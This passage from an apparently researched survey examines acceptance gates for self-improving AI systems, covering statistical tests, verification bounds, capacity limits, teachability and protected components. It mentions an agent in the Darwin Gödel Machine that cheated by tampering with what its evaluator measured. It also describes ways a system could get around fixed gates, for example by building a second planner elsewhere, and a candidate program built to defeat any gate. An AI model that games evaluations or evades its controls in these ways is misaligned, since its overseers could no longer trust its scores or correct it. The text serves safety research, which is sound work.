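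They compared TRUST with four other gates on two sets of reading questions and one set of programming problems, using two language models. Each of the six combinations of task set and model had five runs of 30 rounds, with 200 tasks for validation and 300 separate tasks to measure the results. One of the other gates was greedy and accepted any higher score. Two were versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine with different bounds. The fourth was PACE (Zayx Shawn, 2026), which uses the same kind of betting test but limits the chance of a false acceptance only within a single round. The table averages the results over the six combinations.

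| Gate | Final gain in points | Accepted updates that were no better | Good candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding bound | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein bound | 0 | None accepted | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.84 | 2.78% | 14% |

Nearly half the updates the greedy gate accepted were no better than what they replaced, but the gate still finished only about a point behind TRUST, and ahead of it in two of the six combinations. With five runs each, a one-point difference could be luck. TRUST's clearer advantage was steadier progress. The largest fall in the true score during a run averaged 0.05 points with TRUST and almost 5 points with the greedy gate.

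The Statistical Gödel Machines did badly because they had too little data. With 200 paired tests, Hoeffding's inequality at the 2.5% level requires a measured gain of 19 points. The version with this bound accepted only three updates across all its runs.

TRUST's measured rate was 2.78%, but with the settings in these experiments, its theorem would have allowed an expected 30% of accepted updates to lose 10 points or more. The low rate is encouraging for similar tasks, but there is no proof that it would be as low elsewhere. PACE had an even lower rate, but no guarantee for the whole sequence.

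SEA, an agent design that Biswa Sengupta described in 2026, includes tests that remain valid whenever they are stopped, and one of its gates builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine. An agent that changes itself may also change which tasks it gets. For example, a faster planner might lead the warehouse to take on more urgent orders, so the old test orders would no longer be typical. According to Wu and colleagues, SEA does not prove that the combined system is safe when the agent's own changes shift the data in this way.

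### What the tests do not cover

All these tests compare averages, so they are poor at detecting rare catastrophes. Suppose a new planner raises the share of orders delivered on time by 2 percentage points but drives into someone once in 100,000 orders. A test of 59,000 trials would have a 55% chance of including no such accident. If one did happen, the gate would count it as a single failed order and probably still accept the planner. To show with 95% confidence that accidents happen less than once in a million orders, the gate would need about three million trials without an accident. A trap can also cause harm during the test, unless the gate uses old records or a simulation.

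A test also cannot correct the wrong objective. If the gate counts scans instead of deliveries, more data will only strengthen the evidence that the new planner produces more scans. The guarantees also apply only if the candidate cannot alter the gate, the budget or the test data.

The environment must also stay the same. A planner that does well on autumn orders may fail in the December rush. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier protection against bio-creep holds only if all the data come from one unchanging source. Thomas and colleagues make a similar assumption and warn that their guarantees are only approximate when it fails.

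Feng and colleagues simulated what happens when the better of two versions keeps changing over time. Their strict rule approved updates that looked good at the time of the test but were worse on average. Specificity averaged 68.7% over the whole period, compared with 71.1% for software that was never updated. They recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using such a rule. They also suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic tests for the updates in between.

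## Does a lifetime limit on mistakes bring improvement to a halt?

If the robot never stops proposing new planners, a gate with a lifetime error budget has to keep making its tests stricter, so it also rejects more good planners.

For the candidate that wins 55% of its trials, the betting test's power falls from 28.7% at the 5% level to 4.6% by the tenth test. Wu and colleagues calculated that it falls to 1.0% by the fortieth, when even the best possible test with 512 trials would accept the candidate only 4.0% of the time.

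Improvement can continue even as the chance of accepting a good change falls. If the nth good candidate passed with probability 1/n, the expected number of accepted changes would reach about 14 after a million candidates and keep growing without limit. With a probability of 1/n², that number would never exceed 1.65. Whether improvement halts therefore depends on how fast a lifetime limit forces the chance down.

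### Two requirements that pull apart

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) sets two requirements for a gate that works forever. Let fₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth candidate if it is unsafe, and pₙ the probability that it accepts the candidate if it is safe.

f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + … is finite

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite

The first requirement is meant to leave the system some chance of never accepting an unsafe change. The second excludes gates that are safe only because they reject almost everything. If every candidate were safe, the second sum would be the expected number of accepted changes.

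The gate checks some features of each candidate, such as its test scores, and accepts the candidate if they fall in a certain region. Scrivens proves in four steps that such a gate usually can't meet both requirements.

1. pₙ is the share of safe candidates whose features fall in the region. It can also be calculated from the unsafe candidates in the region, if each one counts in proportion to its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common its features are among safe candidates than among unsafe ones.
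2. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, splits this calculation into two factors. One depends on the likelihood ratios in the region. The other is fₙ raised to a power β between 0 and 1.
3. Extending the first factor to all possible features can only increase it, and it then no longer depends on the gate. Call the result C. This gives the inequality that links the two requirements: pₙ ≤ C × fₙ^β.
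4. Suppose fₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nˢ, for some s greater than 1. If β is close enough to 1, s × β is also greater than 1, so the sum of all the fₙ^β is finite. The sum of the pₙ must then be finite too.

The last step also requires very large likelihood ratios to be rare enough, as they are for two overlapping bell curves. If the curves are one standard deviation apart, β can be 2/3 and C is about 2.7. If a gate then runs its nth test at level 0.05/(n(n + 1)), as in the Statistical Gödel Machine, the expected number of good changes it ever accepts is at most about 1.1.

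### A million changes

Scrivens also works out the most a gate can achieve over a limited number of changes. Suppose the robot will propose a million planners. The scores of unsafe planners follow a bell curve, and those of safe planners follow the same curve moved up by one standard deviation. The gate's false-acceptance probabilities must add up to no more than 1.

Dividing this budget equally among the tests works best, because each increase in one test's share adds less power than the last. Each test then has a false-acceptance probability of one in a million, which requires a pass mark 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe planner's score. That is still 3.75 standard deviations above the average safe planner's score, so a safe planner passes only 0.0087% of the time. If all million planners were safe, the gate would accept about 87.

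| Number of candidates | Most good changes the gate can expect to accept |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 |
| 100,000 | 54.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 |

A total of 1 is a generous budget, because if all the candidates were unsafe, the gate would accept at least one of them 63% of the time. With a total of 5%, the gate could accept only about 8 good changes in a million on average.

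### Where the argument has gaps

The fourth step of the proof fails if the budget shrinks slowly enough. One such schedule sets fₙ to 1/(n × (ln n)²) from the third test onwards. These probabilities have a finite sum, but the sum of fₙ^β is infinite for every β below 1. With the two bell curves, the best test then meets both requirements, and the number of accepted changes grows without limit, although very slowly. Scrivens acknowledges this exception but notes that the limits in the table still apply.

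The theorem also assumes that safe and unsafe candidates overlap, meaning that an unsafe candidate can have any features a safe one can. Without this overlap, the gate could avoid mistakes by accepting only candidates with features that no unsafe candidate has. Scrivens considers overlap practically unavoidable, and in three simulated robots he measured a separation of less than 0.1 standard deviations between safe and unsafe candidates. But those candidates were random changes to a controller's parameters. A system that designs its changes may produce candidates that are easier to tell apart, or harder if it learns what the gate accepts. The proof also covers only continuous parameters, so it doesn't apply directly to edits of code or prompts.

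The experiments add less support for the theorem than they seem to. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) reports that none of eighteen classifiers (programs trained to tell safe changes from unsafe ones) met the two requirements. Most failed because they kept accepting unsafe changes at a roughly constant rate, which eventually exceeds any finite limit on mistakes whether or not the theorem is true. One classifier that he retrained during the run failed in the opposite way, rejecting every change after step 42.

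### A narrower result about stagnation

Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for gates that run a fresh test on every candidate. They assume that the levels of all the tests add up to no more than a fixed total. They also assume that, for some number C, no set of test results is more than C times as likely for the actual candidate as for one that is no better than the incumbent. C therefore limits how informative a test can be.

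A good candidate's chance of passing is then at most C times the level of its test. Over all the tests, the expected number of accepted changes is at most C times the budget. This number is finite, so the gate will almost certainly stop accepting changes eventually.

The point where improvement halts may be extremely far away. In a test of 512 win-or-lose trials, a candidate that always wins is 2⁵¹² times as likely to win every trial as one that wins half the time. With a budget of 5%, the limit is about 7 × 10¹⁵² accepted changes.

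Scrivens and Wu et al. use the same idea. Evidence of limited strength can't make a gate much more likely to accept good candidates than bad ones, so a gate that almost never accepts bad candidates must also reject most good ones. Both results imply that a gate will accept only finitely many good changes if the evidence for each change stays limited and the error budget for each shrinks quickly.

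The two results make different assumptions about the evidence. Scrivens allows arbitrarily large likelihood ratios if they are rare, but his theorem then has the exception for slowly shrinking budgets. Wu and colleagues require a fixed upper limit on the ratios, which excludes the bell curves, but their result holds however the gate divides a finite budget. It also allows the candidates and tests to change from one attempt to the next, while Scrivens's main theorem keeps the same two distributions throughout.

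Scrivens argues that gates for self-improving AI should rely on verification instead of classification. Wu and colleagues argue that a lifetime limit on mistakes does not by itself imply stagnation, because a gate might gather more evidence or share it between tests. Their conclusion fits the mathematics better, since both proofs also assume a limit on how much the gate can learn about each candidate.

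### More evidence for each test

If the gate in the million-planner example averages 37 independent measurements of each planner instead of taking one, random variation falls about sixfold, leaving the safe and unsafe planners about six standard deviations apart. At the same one-in-a-million level, the gate then accepts 91% of safe planners, or about 908,000 instead of 87. Measuring the same features again would not help, so the extra measurements must come from new trials that provide new information.

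Under the earlier formula for paired tests, even the millionth test needs only about 9,900 trials to have 90% power to detect a 10-point gain. A gate that can run that many trials can go on accepting most gains of that size indefinitely while keeping its lifetime risk below 5%.

Improvements usually get smaller as a system gets better, and a 1-point gain takes a hundred times as many trials to detect as a 10-point gain. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for agents that rewrite their prompts, code and tools while their language model stays the same. It separates the tasks the agent currently fails from those it completes, because a change that helps with the failed tasks may harm performance on the others.

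Their first rule accepts a candidate only if its gains on failed tasks outweigh the largest loss the gate permits on the others. Suppose the robot fails 20% of orders, and the gate lets its success rate on the other 80% change by up to 3 percentage points on average. In the worst case, the overall success rate drops by 2.4 points, so the candidate must gain more than 2.4 points plus an allowance for measurement error from the orders that used to fail.

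Once the robot fails only 2% of orders, the largest possible gain is 2 points, which is less than the permitted loss of 2.94. The gate therefore rejects every candidate, including planners that would do no harm. With these settings, the gate can't approve any candidate once the robot succeeds on about 97.1% of orders, however much data it collects and with or without a lifetime budget.

The second rule replaces the largest permitted loss with an estimate of the candidate's own loss. If a new planner loses only 0.1 points on orders that used to succeed, the gate can approve a half-point gain, provided its measurements are precise enough. Cai and colleagues prove that this rule can approve improvements beyond the first rule's ceiling.

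Precision still takes more trial runs near a perfect score. Let u be the remaining distance to that score. In the hardest cases that Cai and colleagues construct, the number of runs needed by any gate with reasonable error rates grows at least in proportion to 1/u. Their second rule can work if the number of tasks and the number of runs per task each grow roughly as 1/u². Halving u could therefore quadruple both numbers, multiplying the total number of runs by 16.

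Another experiment tested whether a stalled system lacks good candidates or lacks the evidence to accept them. Agents generated 288 changes to a program that solves data-science coding problems. In extra tests, 95 of the changes appeared to meet the target for improvement without too much disruption, but the gate had approved only two. The estimates were rough. For one method of generating changes, the plausible share of good ones ranged from 13.5% to 64.6%.

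The gate rejected one change that was clearly good. In new runs, the change raised the score on the extra tasks by at least 5.5 points, with 95% confidence. The gate had estimated a gain of 14.6 points from tasks that used to fail, but it had used only 48 tasks. That was too little evidence to establish the target gain of 5 points, because the lower confidence bound was only 3.8.

More testing doesn't help if the agent stops producing good candidates. Cai and colleagues construct an example in which an accepted change improves the agent but leaves it unable to generate another improvement. Like the tests in the previous section, their guarantees concern average scores, so they don't rule out rare disasters.

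### Allowing a steady rate of mistakes

A gate can also keep its power by limiting the rate of mistakes, as TRUST does, instead of the chance of ever making one.

If the gate keeps every test at the 1% level, and the two bell curves are again one standard deviation apart, it accepts 9.2% of safe candidates indefinitely. It would accept about 92 of 1,000 safe candidates and about 10 of 1,000 unsafe ones. It would accept about 10 more unsafe ones from the next 2,000 candidates in the same mix.

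Wu and colleagues stress that this is a different aim, not a more powerful way to achieve the original one. If any of the ten unsafe changes could be a trap, the chance of avoiding every trap falls towards zero as the mistakes accumulate. An owner could use a lifetime limit for changes that might be irreversible and a rate limit for the rest, but somebody would first have to sort the changes correctly.

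### Proving a narrow property

Scrivens's own solution is to prove that every small enough change is safe. Suppose the robot's current planner keeps it at least 30 centimetres from every shelf in 100 test situations, and changing the planner's numerical settings by a total distance d moves the robot's path by at most 600d centimetres. Any planner whose settings are less than 0.05 (30/600) from the current ones will therefore avoid the shelves in those situations.

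In general, the gate divides the safety margin m by a Lipschitz constant L, the most the behaviour can change per unit change in the settings. The result is the radius of a ball around the current settings, and the gate accepts every candidate inside it. If m and L are correct, the gate never accepts an unsafe candidate, so it uses none of its error budget.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. The gate still accepts or rejects each candidate by a feature, its distance from the old settings. But the ball contains no unsafe candidates, so safe and unsafe candidates don't overlap there. The gate therefore needs a feature that separates some safe changes from all unsafe ones, and a proof is one way to find such a feature.

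The ball can be very small. For a simulated controller with 240 parameters, the gate accepted all 500 random changes in one run, but these were about 30 times smaller than the changes Scrivens used to test the classifiers. It would have accepted fewer than one in a million changes of the larger size. Scrivens compares the 87 acceptances in the table with about 500,000 for a ball, but this doesn't account for how much each change improves the system. The ball also guarantees only that a change is safe, so the gate accepts useless changes as readily as good ones.

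Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by changing 147,456 added parameters. He called a version safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. The gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes, and all 50 versions he sampled inside the ball were safe.

The claim of zero false acceptances for GPT-2 depends on an estimate of L. Scrivens measured how perplexity responded to sample changes and multiplied the result by five as a precaution. The estimate could still be too low if perplexity responds more steeply in a direction he didn't try. Fifty successes are also compatible with an unsafe share of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. The test hardly challenged the method, because Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, while dividing the margin by L gives about 97.

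He does have proven constants for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, but at that size the proven radius is about 800 times smaller than the estimated one.

Even a correct proof covers only the property the designers wrote down. A version of GPT-2 with low perplexity may still write dangerous instructions. A planner that avoids the shelves in 100 situations may hit one in the next situation, or it may pursue scans instead of deliveries.

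To move beyond the ball, the system has to test a new point and draw another ball around it. If that test relies on samples from a real warehouse, each move risks a mistake, and the lifetime budget becomes a problem again. But the system needs fewer tests, because one test can cover many small changes.

Moving the ball doesn't guarantee lasting progress either. Scrivens trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets without entering forbidden zones. In a typical run, the best behaviour lay close to the zones, so the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten balls. In that run, the arm's score stopped improving after the sixth ball. In one of five runs, the gate also made 6 false acceptances in 400 checks.

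He then used moving balls while training Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The safety test consisted of ten hostile prompts, and the model passed it all 42 times. In a second run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 tests, and the final version counted as unsafe. The balls saved about as much testing in both runs, which Scrivens takes as evidence that the method works with any safety test. But the model had passed the ten-prompt test every time, and a proof about the size of a change could not have shown what that test left out.

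## Does limiting what may be changed make self-improvement safer?

Scrivens's ball limits the size of each change. Designers can also limit the range of systems that a whole series of changes may reach, or forbid changes to certain parts, such as the goal or the gate. One kind of limit doesn't replace the others. A robot that rewrites its planner one line at a time could, after a thousand changes, end up with a planner its owners would never have accepted in one step. And even a tiny change to the gate may be enough to let any later change through.

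### Small pieces of knowledge, judged by experience

Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, propose a class of systems called experience-based AI. Unlike the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in 2003, these systems don't rely on proofs about the future. The researchers doubt that such proofs would make a system safe, because a machine could perfect its pursuit of a goal that its designers had got wrong. Steunebrink adds, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, that a proof may not apply in circumstances the designers didn't foresee.

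An experience-based system stores its knowledge in granules, very small pieces that still have some structure. The system grows from a seed supplied by its designers. Steunebrink's workshop slides, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2017), require every change to be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible.

Suppose the robot often gets held up in aisle seven after three o'clock. It adds a small rule that predicts a delay there, without changing its other rules. Each time the rule makes a prediction, the robot compares it with what happens and adjusts the rule's rating. If the rating falls too low, the robot deletes the rule and keeps its older knowledge. The evidence for each change comes entirely from the past, as in the success-story algorithm, but the robot rates each rule separately instead of keeping or undoing all changes since a checkpoint.

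The design also separates knowledge from goals and constraints, so a new fact about the aisles doesn't change the robot's goals. A controller combines the two to choose actions, and simulates an action before taking it.

One such system has been built. AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, learned by observation to take part in real-time dialogue with people. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber call it a proof of concept. It shows that a machine can learn a difficult task this way, but the claim that it would stay safe through a long series of self-improvements rests on argument. Teachers would have to train the system to understand its constraints and test that understanding under pressure, and the 2016 paper offers only steps towards a theory of such tests.

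A small change can also have a large effect. Deleting one minus sign from a planner may send the robot to the farthest shelf instead of the nearest. Separate granules make such accidents less likely, but two that are harmless on their own can cause damage together. One might lead the robot to use the cold store as a short cut, and another to save time by leaving doors open behind wide loads. Both earn good ratings until the robot takes a wide load through the cold store, leaves the door open, and the food spoils. If the damage is permanent, the bad rating comes too late. A simulation helps only if the robot's model predicts the damage.

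Even if every granule is harmless, a robot that keeps adding them may eventually fit its past experience so closely that the fit is a poor guide to the future.

### Limiting where the changes can lead

Suppose the robot predicts from an order's weight whether the order will be late. It starts with rules that have a single cut-off, such as "late if it weighs at least 8 kilos". The robot can classify any single order as late or on time by moving the cut-off. But with a 5-kilo order and a 10-kilo order, no cut-off classifies the lighter one as late and the heavier one as on time.

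The capacity of a family of rules, also called its VC dimension, is the largest number of cases, suitably chosen, for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The cut-off rules have a capacity of 1. Rules with one range of weights, such as "late if it weighs between 5 and 8 kilos", have a capacity of only 2, because they can't call the lightest and heaviest of three orders late and the middle one on time. Each additional range adds 2 to the capacity.

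If the robot adds a new range whenever a prediction fails, every change improves its fit to past orders. With no limit on the number of ranges, it could fit any record perfectly, even if coin tosses had decided which orders were late. In that case, it would predict new orders no better than chance.

*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025; later revised and renamed *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*) turns this concern into a theorem. The theorem concerns a strong guarantee that, for any desired accuracy, some number of examples is enough to learn to that accuracy, whatever the distribution of the data. A self-modifying system keeps this guarantee if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity of all the rules it could reach through changes it would accept.

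To see why a limit is enough, let K be the capacity of all the reachable rules taken together, and let the robot have m independent examples from one unchanging source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every reachable rule at once, where c is a constant:

gap between measured error and true error ≤ c × √((K + ln(1/δ))/m)

Whatever series of changes the robot makes, it ends with one of these rules, so the gap between its measured error and its true error has a small upper limit. If it picks the rule with the lowest measured error, its true error is higher than the lowest it could have reached by at most twice that limit. The formula for the limit doesn't include the number of changes.

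If there is no limit, then for any number of examples m, the reachable rules can label some set of 2m cases in every possible way. Suppose coin tosses decide the labels and all 2m cases are equally common. After m examples, the robot has seen at most half the cases and can only guess the labels of the rest, so on average it is wrong at least a quarter of the time. Some reachable rule labels every case correctly, but the robot can't tell which one from the examples. This holds for every m, so no number of examples is always enough.

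This is a classical theorem of learning theory, applied to everything a self-modifying system could become. The limit must apply to all the reachable rules taken together. The paper originally limited the capacity of each version of the system separately, which isn't enough. If each new planner contains a single fixed rule, it can't label even one case in two ways, so its capacity is 0. But a robot that can switch to any of infinitely many such planners can still fit any record. The revised paper therefore measures the capacity of all the reachable rules as one family. For the same reason, a robot that can change its planner, memory and tools needs one limit on what they can do in combination, because separate limits may not control the total.

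### A gate with two conditions

Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a gate that enforces such a limit. It accepts a candidate only if both of these conditions hold:

1. On a separate set of validation data, the candidate's measured error is lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement the gate should accept.
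2. All the candidate's rules belong to a family with a capacity of at most K, which the designers chose before looking at the validation data.

The gate doubles ε because chance may make the incumbent's measured performance too low and the candidate's too high, each by up to ε. Even then, a candidate that passes is better than the incumbent by at least τ.

The table shows what this requires with 10,000 validation orders, a δ of 5% and a τ of 1 percentage point. The paper doesn't specify the constant c, so the table uses c = 1.

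| Weight ranges allowed | Capacity | Possible gap ε, in points | Required fall in measured error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 4.8 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 200 | 14.2 | 29.5 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | Over 100 | No candidate can pass |

Unlike the statistical gates described earlier, this gate doesn't use up part of an error budget on every test, because one bound covers the whole family of rules at once. It can reuse the same validation data for any number of candidates, and the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't a real improvement stays below δ. But its wide margin means that it rejects many small improvements and can accept only a finite number of changes. If the robot starts with an error of 20% and each change must remove at least 1 percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes.

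The first version of the paper reported simulations, which the revision leaves out. The gate accepted a few early changes and then no more, ending with a loss of 0.350 on the test data. A policy that kept increasing capacity ended with a loss of 0.409. The gate used both a validation test and a capacity limit, so this comparison can't show how much the limit contributed.

The paper also proves that some systems will cross the boundary by themselves. If a system's utility function rewards extra capacity, and the system can always find a change that adds capacity without worsening its fit to the data, it will keep accepting such changes forever. Few designers would reward capacity for its own sake, but a robot that judges itself by its fit to past orders has a similar incentive whenever an extra weight range would remove an error.

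### What large networks show about the limit

Modern neural networks have very large capacity by this measure and often predict well anyway. For a common type of network with W parameters, Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest estimating capacity as a constant times W × ln W. With a constant of 1, a network with a million parameters has an estimated capacity of about 14 million. By the formula above, again with c at 1, reducing the gap to 1 point would take about 140 billion examples, but engineers train useful networks of this size on far fewer.

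The bound is so pessimistic because capacity includes everything a network could fit, even nonsense. Training tends to find simpler patterns, and real data usually contain such patterns. A system that exceeds the capacity limit loses a guarantee that covers the worst possible data, but it may still predict well.

The first version of the paper replied that the risk builds up over hundreds of expansions until no such tendency can rescue the system. The theorem shows only that some distribution of data would make the learner fail, and the orders in a real warehouse may look nothing like that distribution. The revision more carefully describes limiting capacity as a condition for keeping worst-case guarantees, "not a claim that overparameterized models fail".

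On a real computer, some limit always exists. A planner that fits into a gigabyte of memory can take at most 2 to the power of 8 billion forms. A family of rules with capacity K must contain at least 2ᴷ different rules, so the capacity of all such planners together is at most 8 billion. The theorem's condition then holds automatically, but the guarantee is useless without an impractically large amount of data. Its practical value depends on how the capacity compares with the number of examples.

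The limit can therefore grow as data arrive. The first version of the paper suggests a capacity proportional to the square root of the number of orders. With a constant of 1, that allows a capacity of 100 after 10,000 orders and 1,000 after a million. The gap shrinks from about 10 points to about 3, so the robot can become more flexible while its measurements become more reliable. It loses this protection if its capacity grows much faster than the number of orders.

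Too little capacity is also dangerous. The paper gives an example in which a learner must find a cut-off among the whole numbers. The rules have a capacity of only 1, but the learner needs enough memory to store the cut-off, which may be arbitrarily large. If it moves to a machine with a fixed amount of memory, it will confuse some cut-offs with others, however many examples it sees. A gate that checks only the upper limit on capacity would not detect this problem.

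### Staying open to correction

The same researchers worry that a system could keep its skills while losing the ability to learn from people. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) calls an agent teachable if it can still take in corrections, new constraints and new goals after any series of permitted changes.

Suppose the robot learns both from its delivery times and from its owners' complaints. Complaints usually make it slower, so it accepts a change to its learning rule that gives them less weight. It still delivers well and passes all the usual tests. Then a customer who uses a wheelchair starts visiting the warehouse, and the owners tell the robot to keep the aisles clear. Before the change, ten complaints would have taught it to do so everywhere, but now they have almost no effect, or it clears only the spot where someone complained.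 This can happen without the robot having any plan to resist its owners, and a behavioural test given before the new instruction would not have revealed the problem.

The paper recommends testing for this directly. Before accepting a change, engineers would give a copy of the candidate a fixed set of corrections and measure how much its behaviour improves in new situations. The gate would reject a candidate that improves less than a set minimum. Designers could also reserve some of the system's capacity for corrections, so that ordinary learning can't use it up.

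The evidence is thin so far. In a small experiment with artificial data, researchers trained one classifier up to a fixed budget, measured by the total size of its training steps, and another to 2.4 times that budget. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. Both then received the same corrective training. On new correction examples, accuracy rose by 0.50 points for the first classifier and 0.44 for the second, with reported spreads of 0.39 and 0.33 points. The 0.06-point difference is in the predicted direction but far smaller than the spreads. Neither classifier rewrote its own learning rule, so the experiment tested the effects of long training, not self-modification.

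The paper acknowledges that preserving teachability has drawbacks. Capacity kept in reserve can't make deliveries faster today. The paper compares this reserve to a vehicle's braking distance, which is worth keeping when mistakes are serious. An agent that readily accepts corrections may also accept them from the wrong person, so the owners have to protect the channel through which corrections arrive.

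Steunebrink expects that people will be unable to control an AI much more powerful than themselves, so it will have to control itself. In his slides, he therefore says that its ethical constraints must become stable before it can stop anyone from switching it off. This is sensible if its teachers got the constraints right, but stability would also preserve any mistake they made, and an agent that had remained teachable would be easier to repair.

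### Parts the system may not rewrite

The robot must not be able to remove the limits its owners choose. Wang, Dorchen and Jin state that their guarantee holds only if the gate can't change or every permitted change to it preserves the same capacity limit. The Statistical Gödel Machine and similar gates need the same protection. Owners could run the gate on a separate computer, build part of it into hardware, or require someone outside the system to approve each change.

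A designer has to decide exactly what to protect. Protecting the words "deliver orders quickly" achieves little if the robot can rewrite the program that counts deliveries or edit the acceptance rule to ignore the count. Even if the robot can't change any of these, it may tamper with what they measure, as the cheating agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

In experience-based AI, designers similarly give the system drives, which are built-in goals it can't delete. But Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber concede that careful programming can't stop a system from getting around its drives by other means, such as operating on its own hardware. This is one reason they want teachers to test whether the system has come to value its drives and constraints.

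*Goals That Grow Back* (Goertzel, 2026) argues that even a tamper-proof gate isn't enough, because it checks only the changes that a system chooses. Forgetting, data corruption or quiet interference can also damage goals. Goertzel argues that if the sentence stating a system's goal were deleted, nothing in most present AI systems would restore the goal. In a person, memories and habits would probably restore a value such as honesty, and he wants AI systems to hold their values in the same way. The memories from which a system learned a value, and the links between that value and the system's decisions, would survive in many places, and repair rules would rebuild any missing parts.

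In his account, values drift at a steady rate under a perfect gate without repair, while perfect repair without a gate can fail in one step if the system approves a change too large to repair. With both, the drift stays within a fixed limit as long as repair between changes removes more than the next change and any new damage add. Suppose each change, together with any damage, moves the robot at most 2 units away from its goal. Without repair, a hundred changes could take it 200 units away. If repair halves the distance after each change, the robot never gets more than 4 units away, however many changes it makes.

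Goertzel developed the mathematics with the help of AI agents. He describes how to test it by damaging copies of a system in a sandbox and timing their recovery, but he had not yet run these experiments when he wrote. His design still needs a protected part. If repair competes with the system's other work for computing time, an attacker can destroy a value by depriving the repair process of that time, so he wants a higher level of the system to guarantee its resources. If the robot's value is mistaken, its owners may want to delete it, which will be harder if it grows back.

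### Does a fixed part hold back the rest?

A fixed part can limit how far the system improves. In Weaver's arrangement, where a fixed part checks every plan, an excellent route would be useless if that part couldn't verify the argument for it. A fixed part can also become outdated. If the warehouse starts to handle returns, an evaluator that counts only deliveries will score time spent on returns as wasted, and improving the planner will make it better at avoiding them.

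These costs may be acceptable because the parts beneath a fixed upper level can still improve a great deal. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents became much better at coding while its language model, archive and selection procedure stayed fixed. Most neural networks use a learning rule that never changes, yet the same rule can produce a poor chess player or an excellent one. If a system with a fixed upper level can already do what its owners need, they have little reason to let it rewrite that level. Its safety would also be easier to analyse because at least one part would stay the same.

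But a fixed learning rule doesn't guarantee that everything it produces will stay within the intended limits. A planner that can write and run programs might build a second planner elsewhere and follow its advice, without altering any protected files. Even notes the robot leaves for itself could come to act as new instructions. The fixed part is a real limit only if it controls what any program may do to the world, including programs the robot writes later.

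The evaluator also needs to be off limits only to the robot. When the warehouse starts taking returns, its owners can write, test and install a new one. But they can update it only as quickly as they notice that it is outdated and agree on a better one. If the robot's other parts improve every night and the owners review the evaluator once a year, the robot may spend most of that year getting better at the wrong job.

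## What happens when the test and the true goal come apart?

Even when a robot's evaluator is up to date, a change can raise the measured score without raising the true score, as happened with the cheating agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A better gate can't fully solve this, since no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else, as Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem*.

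### A candidate that reads the verdict

The theorem covers any gate that is a program. The gate receives the incumbent and the candidate, always finishes, and outputs "accept" or "reject". To keep the proof simple, Moser and colleagues use a very crude true score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise.

Suppose somebody claims to have a perfect gate, and the incumbent is a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. A candidate can then refute the claim by doing the following:

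1. It runs the gate on the incumbent and on the candidate's own code.
2. If the gate's answer is "accept", it outputs 0.
3. If the gate's answer is "reject", it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts this candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is no better than the incumbent, so the acceptance is false. If the gate rejects it, the candidate outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. The candidate always produces an output because the gate always finishes. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can use its own code in this way.

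The proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does, such as expected deliveries per day, as long as some programs score higher than others. For that score, the candidate would contain a good planner and a bad one, and would run the bad one if the gate accepted the candidate and the good one otherwise.

This result is close to Rice's theorem from 1953, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. Under that theorem, no program can decide for every other program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Once the incumbent is fixed, "scores higher than the incumbent" is a property of this kind. The newer proof also gives an explicit method for constructing a candidate that defeats a given gate.

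Moser and colleagues also cover a task that looks easier, in which a program doesn't have to judge every candidate and only has to pick one improvement from a list whenever the list contains one. They construct a list whose first entry outputs 0 if the program picks it and 1 if it doesn't. The other entries are copies of the incumbent. If the program picks the first entry, that entry is worthless. If it picks a copy, it gains nothing, and if it picks nothing, it misses the first entry, which is now an improvement.

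Randomness doesn't let the gate decide anything new either, though it may keep a candidate from predicting its own verdict. Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time for every candidate. A slower program could go through every possible series of tosses, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever it was at least one half. That program would be a perfect gate without any coins, which the first proof rules out.

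### What the theorem still allows

The theorem rules out a perfect gate, but not a cautious one such as the Gödel machine's, which accepts a change only with a proof that it is an improvement. With the crude score, such a gate must miss infinitely many improvements. Showing that a candidate is better may require proving that the incumbent runs forever, and no sound proof system can prove this for every program that runs forever.

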